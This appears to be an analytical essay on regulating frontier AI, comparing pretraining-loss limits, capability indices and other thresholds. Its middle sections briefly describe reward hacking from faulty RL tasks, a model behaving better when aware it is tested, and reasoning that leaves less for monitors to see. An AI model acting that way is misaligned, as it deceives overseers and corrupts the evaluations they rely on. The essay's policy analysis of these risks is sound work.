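How much a limit would slow progress depends on how fast models improve without better pretraining. Ivanov estimated this from 19 downloadable reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, using a simple equation that predicts a model's ECI score from its perplexity and release date. The equation accounted for 90 per cent of the variation in scores. The estimated gain at fixed perplexity was 6.9 points a year, about half the 13.3 points a year among the best downloadable models. If the same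 ratio held for the leading companies' models, a gain that now takes one year would take nearly two under a limit.

Ivanov treats halving the pace as the most a limit could achieve. Companies that couldn't improve pretraining would put more effort into everything else, so progress might slow by less. Progress could also jump suddenly. OpenAI went from GPT-4o to o1 in about seven months, a gain that would take more than two years at 6.9 points a year if Anthropic's version of the index has roughly the same scale as the original.

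The opposite problem has appeared in 2026, with loss falling much faster than before. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, or seven times as fast. According to 机器之心, METR saw no comparable acceleration in the ECI. A given drop in loss therefore seems to have brought less general ability in 2026 than in earlier years, or ability that the index doesn't measure.

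The faster pace also leaves little time to agree on a limit. OpenAI already has an unreleased model with a loss of 0.732, not far above the level of about 0.7 at which Pachocki expects new abilities. At the faster pace of 0.156 a year, the loss would fall to 0.70 in about two and a half months, compared with almost a year and a half at the old pace.

#### Comparing companies

A common limit needs a common test, which doesn't yet exist. OpenAI measured its models on a sample of its own code, and Anthropic used its own data and units, so only the shapes of the two curves can be compared. OpenAI's curve may also be inconsistent. Don't Worry About the Vase raises the concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change between GPT-4 and GPT-4o in how it splits text into tokens. It also reports that Toby Ord suspects the recent acceleration is partly an artefact of measurement, and that OpenAI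 concedes its test sample is small.

Newer models may do better on OpenAI's test because they train on more code, without being better in general. But Ivanov found that measuring downloadable models on web text, code or a miscellaneous mixture made little difference to the main estimate. This suggests that a shared test wouldn't need exactly the right mixture, though someone independent would have to keep the text secret and run the test.

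#### Gaming and side effects

A developer subject to a limit would want its loss to look worse, and Kaplan's second objection is that it could arrange this with almost no sacrifice. According to 机器之心, a company could change how the learning rate falls at the end of pretraining, add other training goals, or leave a mismatch between the formats of its training text and the test. These changes need not weaken the finished product. Customers pay for what a model can do after all its training, so nobody would complain about a poor loss. A company might also make such changes for innocent reasons and then have no incentive to undo them.

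Kaplan's third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards smaller pretrained models with much heavier reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. Anthropic trains its models on thousands of simulated tasks, and a mistake in how a task gives rewards can teach a model to maximize its score instead of doing what people want. Anthropic linked some recent incidents to such faulty tasks.

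As evidence, Kaplan compares four models that went through the same round of later training. The better pretrained models behaved better on an automated check for misaligned behaviour, where lower scores are better. The smallest, Haiku 5.5, scored 3.19, Sonnet 5.5 scored 3.10, Opus 5.5 scored 2.79 and the largest, Fable 5.2, scored 2.67.

However, Kaplan acknowledges that this evidence is preliminary. Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness that it was being tested, so it may have behaved better than it otherwise would. More importantly, the comparison doesn't include a small model with unusually heavy reinforcement learning, which is the case Kaplan warns about. OpenAI, by contrast, worries that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which leaves less for people to monitor. Kaplan replies that better pretraining also improves the models that do the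 monitoring. Neither company has shown which effect is larger.

The two positions are closer than the exchange may suggest. Pachocki asked for limits based on other measurements as well as perplexity, and Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning. They disagree about how much the limits should depend on loss, and on the published figures Kaplan has the better case. A low loss is a good reason to examine a model closely, but evaluators have little reason to stop examining a model just because its loss is high.

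### Combined capability indices

Kaplan's main alternative is an index of what a model can do after all its training. The ECI estimates one ability score for each model and one difficulty score for each benchmark. The share of a benchmark that a model should get right is

share = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a sets how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. With a = 0.1, a model 10 points above a benchmark's difficulty should get about 73 per cent right, and one 10 points below it about 27 per cent. Epoch AI finds the values that best fit all the published results. Models can therefore share a scale even if they took different tests, and new benchmarks can replace those that have become too easy.

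Epoch AI fixed its scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150, with no human reference point. Researchers could place people on the scale by giving them the same benchmarks, but a single number would describe most people badly. A biologist who got 80 per cent of the biology questions right and 5 per cent of the mathematics questions would receive a middling score that predicted neither result.

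An uneven AI system, such as a model trained mainly for biology, could have a modest index and still be dangerous. An index therefore can't replace specific tests for weapons or cyberattacks, though it can indicate when to run them.

Some evidence suggests that general scores can give this kind of warning. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) compared six ways of predicting how well models would do as agents, including several that first predicted a general score. They used one of these to forecast that the best agents would solve 87 per cent of a well-known set of programming problems by the beginning of 2026. The best published result at that time was about 81 per cent. The general score behind this forecast came from people voting for the better of two chatbot answers, so it still depended on human judgment.

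Index scores are also less exact than they look. Epoch AI gives Gemini 3 Pro a score of 153.99, with a confidence interval from 151.54 to 158.38. At the rate of improvement Epoch AI estimated for the best models, 16.6 points a year, that interval spans about five months of progress. A company whose model scored near a limit could therefore argue in good faith about which side of it the model was on.

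机器之心 reports Kaplan's argument that an index is harder to game than loss, because a company that wants a lower score has to make its product worse or lie. This is broadly right, but the company could also test the model with weaker software around it. GPT-6 Astra's puzzle scores showed how much difference that software can make. Even Anthropic's own comparison used unequal setups, testing Claude models in their best internal setup and OpenAI's in the publicly available one. The rule would have to specify the setup and let someone other than the company run the tests.

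Outsiders would also need access to models that companies haven't released. In November 2026 Anthropic's best internal model scored 186.3, compared with 179.4 for Fable 5.2, its strongest public model. A rule that took effect only on release would not have covered the internal model, although Anthropic was already using it, and internal use is where a model is most likely to speed up AI research.

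Kaplan would therefore combine an index with loss as an early warning, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and a record of how much AI speeds up AI research and how far people remain involved. Evaluators working inside the companies would check the results. The scheme would fit with a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that companies wait a set number of days before using a new frontier model for AI research, which would leave time for the slower tests. Such a combination is harder to game than any one measure, but it needs a rule for cases where the measures disagree. Requiring a closer look after any single alarm would only add some testing, whereas letting a company average the results can hide a dangerous one.

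| Design | Human reference | Timing | Ease of gaming | Link to harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uplift trial | The participants, with and without the model | Late, since a trial can take months | Fairly easy if the developer picks the participants | Strong for the task tested |
| Required skills | Often the skill levels of people who do the task | Early if the rule tolerates missing items | Moderate, since a developer can leave out a method | Strong if the list is complete |
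| Acceleration of research | The pace of staff without AI | Late, unless forecasts count | Moderate, since the company holds the data | Strong for runaway AI progress, weak for weapons |
| Floor and spikes | Average people or specialists on each skill | Early for the floor, later for spikes | Moderate, since results depend on the tests chosen | Indirect for the floor, strong for well-chosen spikes |
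| Training compute | None | Earliest, before training starts | Hard to hide from an auditor, but efficient methods avoid it | Weak |
| Pretraining loss | None, unless someone converts it to a human scale | Early, before reinforcement learning | Easy | Weak, since equal losses can hide unequal abilities |
| Capability index | None, unless people take the tests | After training | Harder, if outsiders control the setup | Moderate for broad risks, weak for specialised ones |
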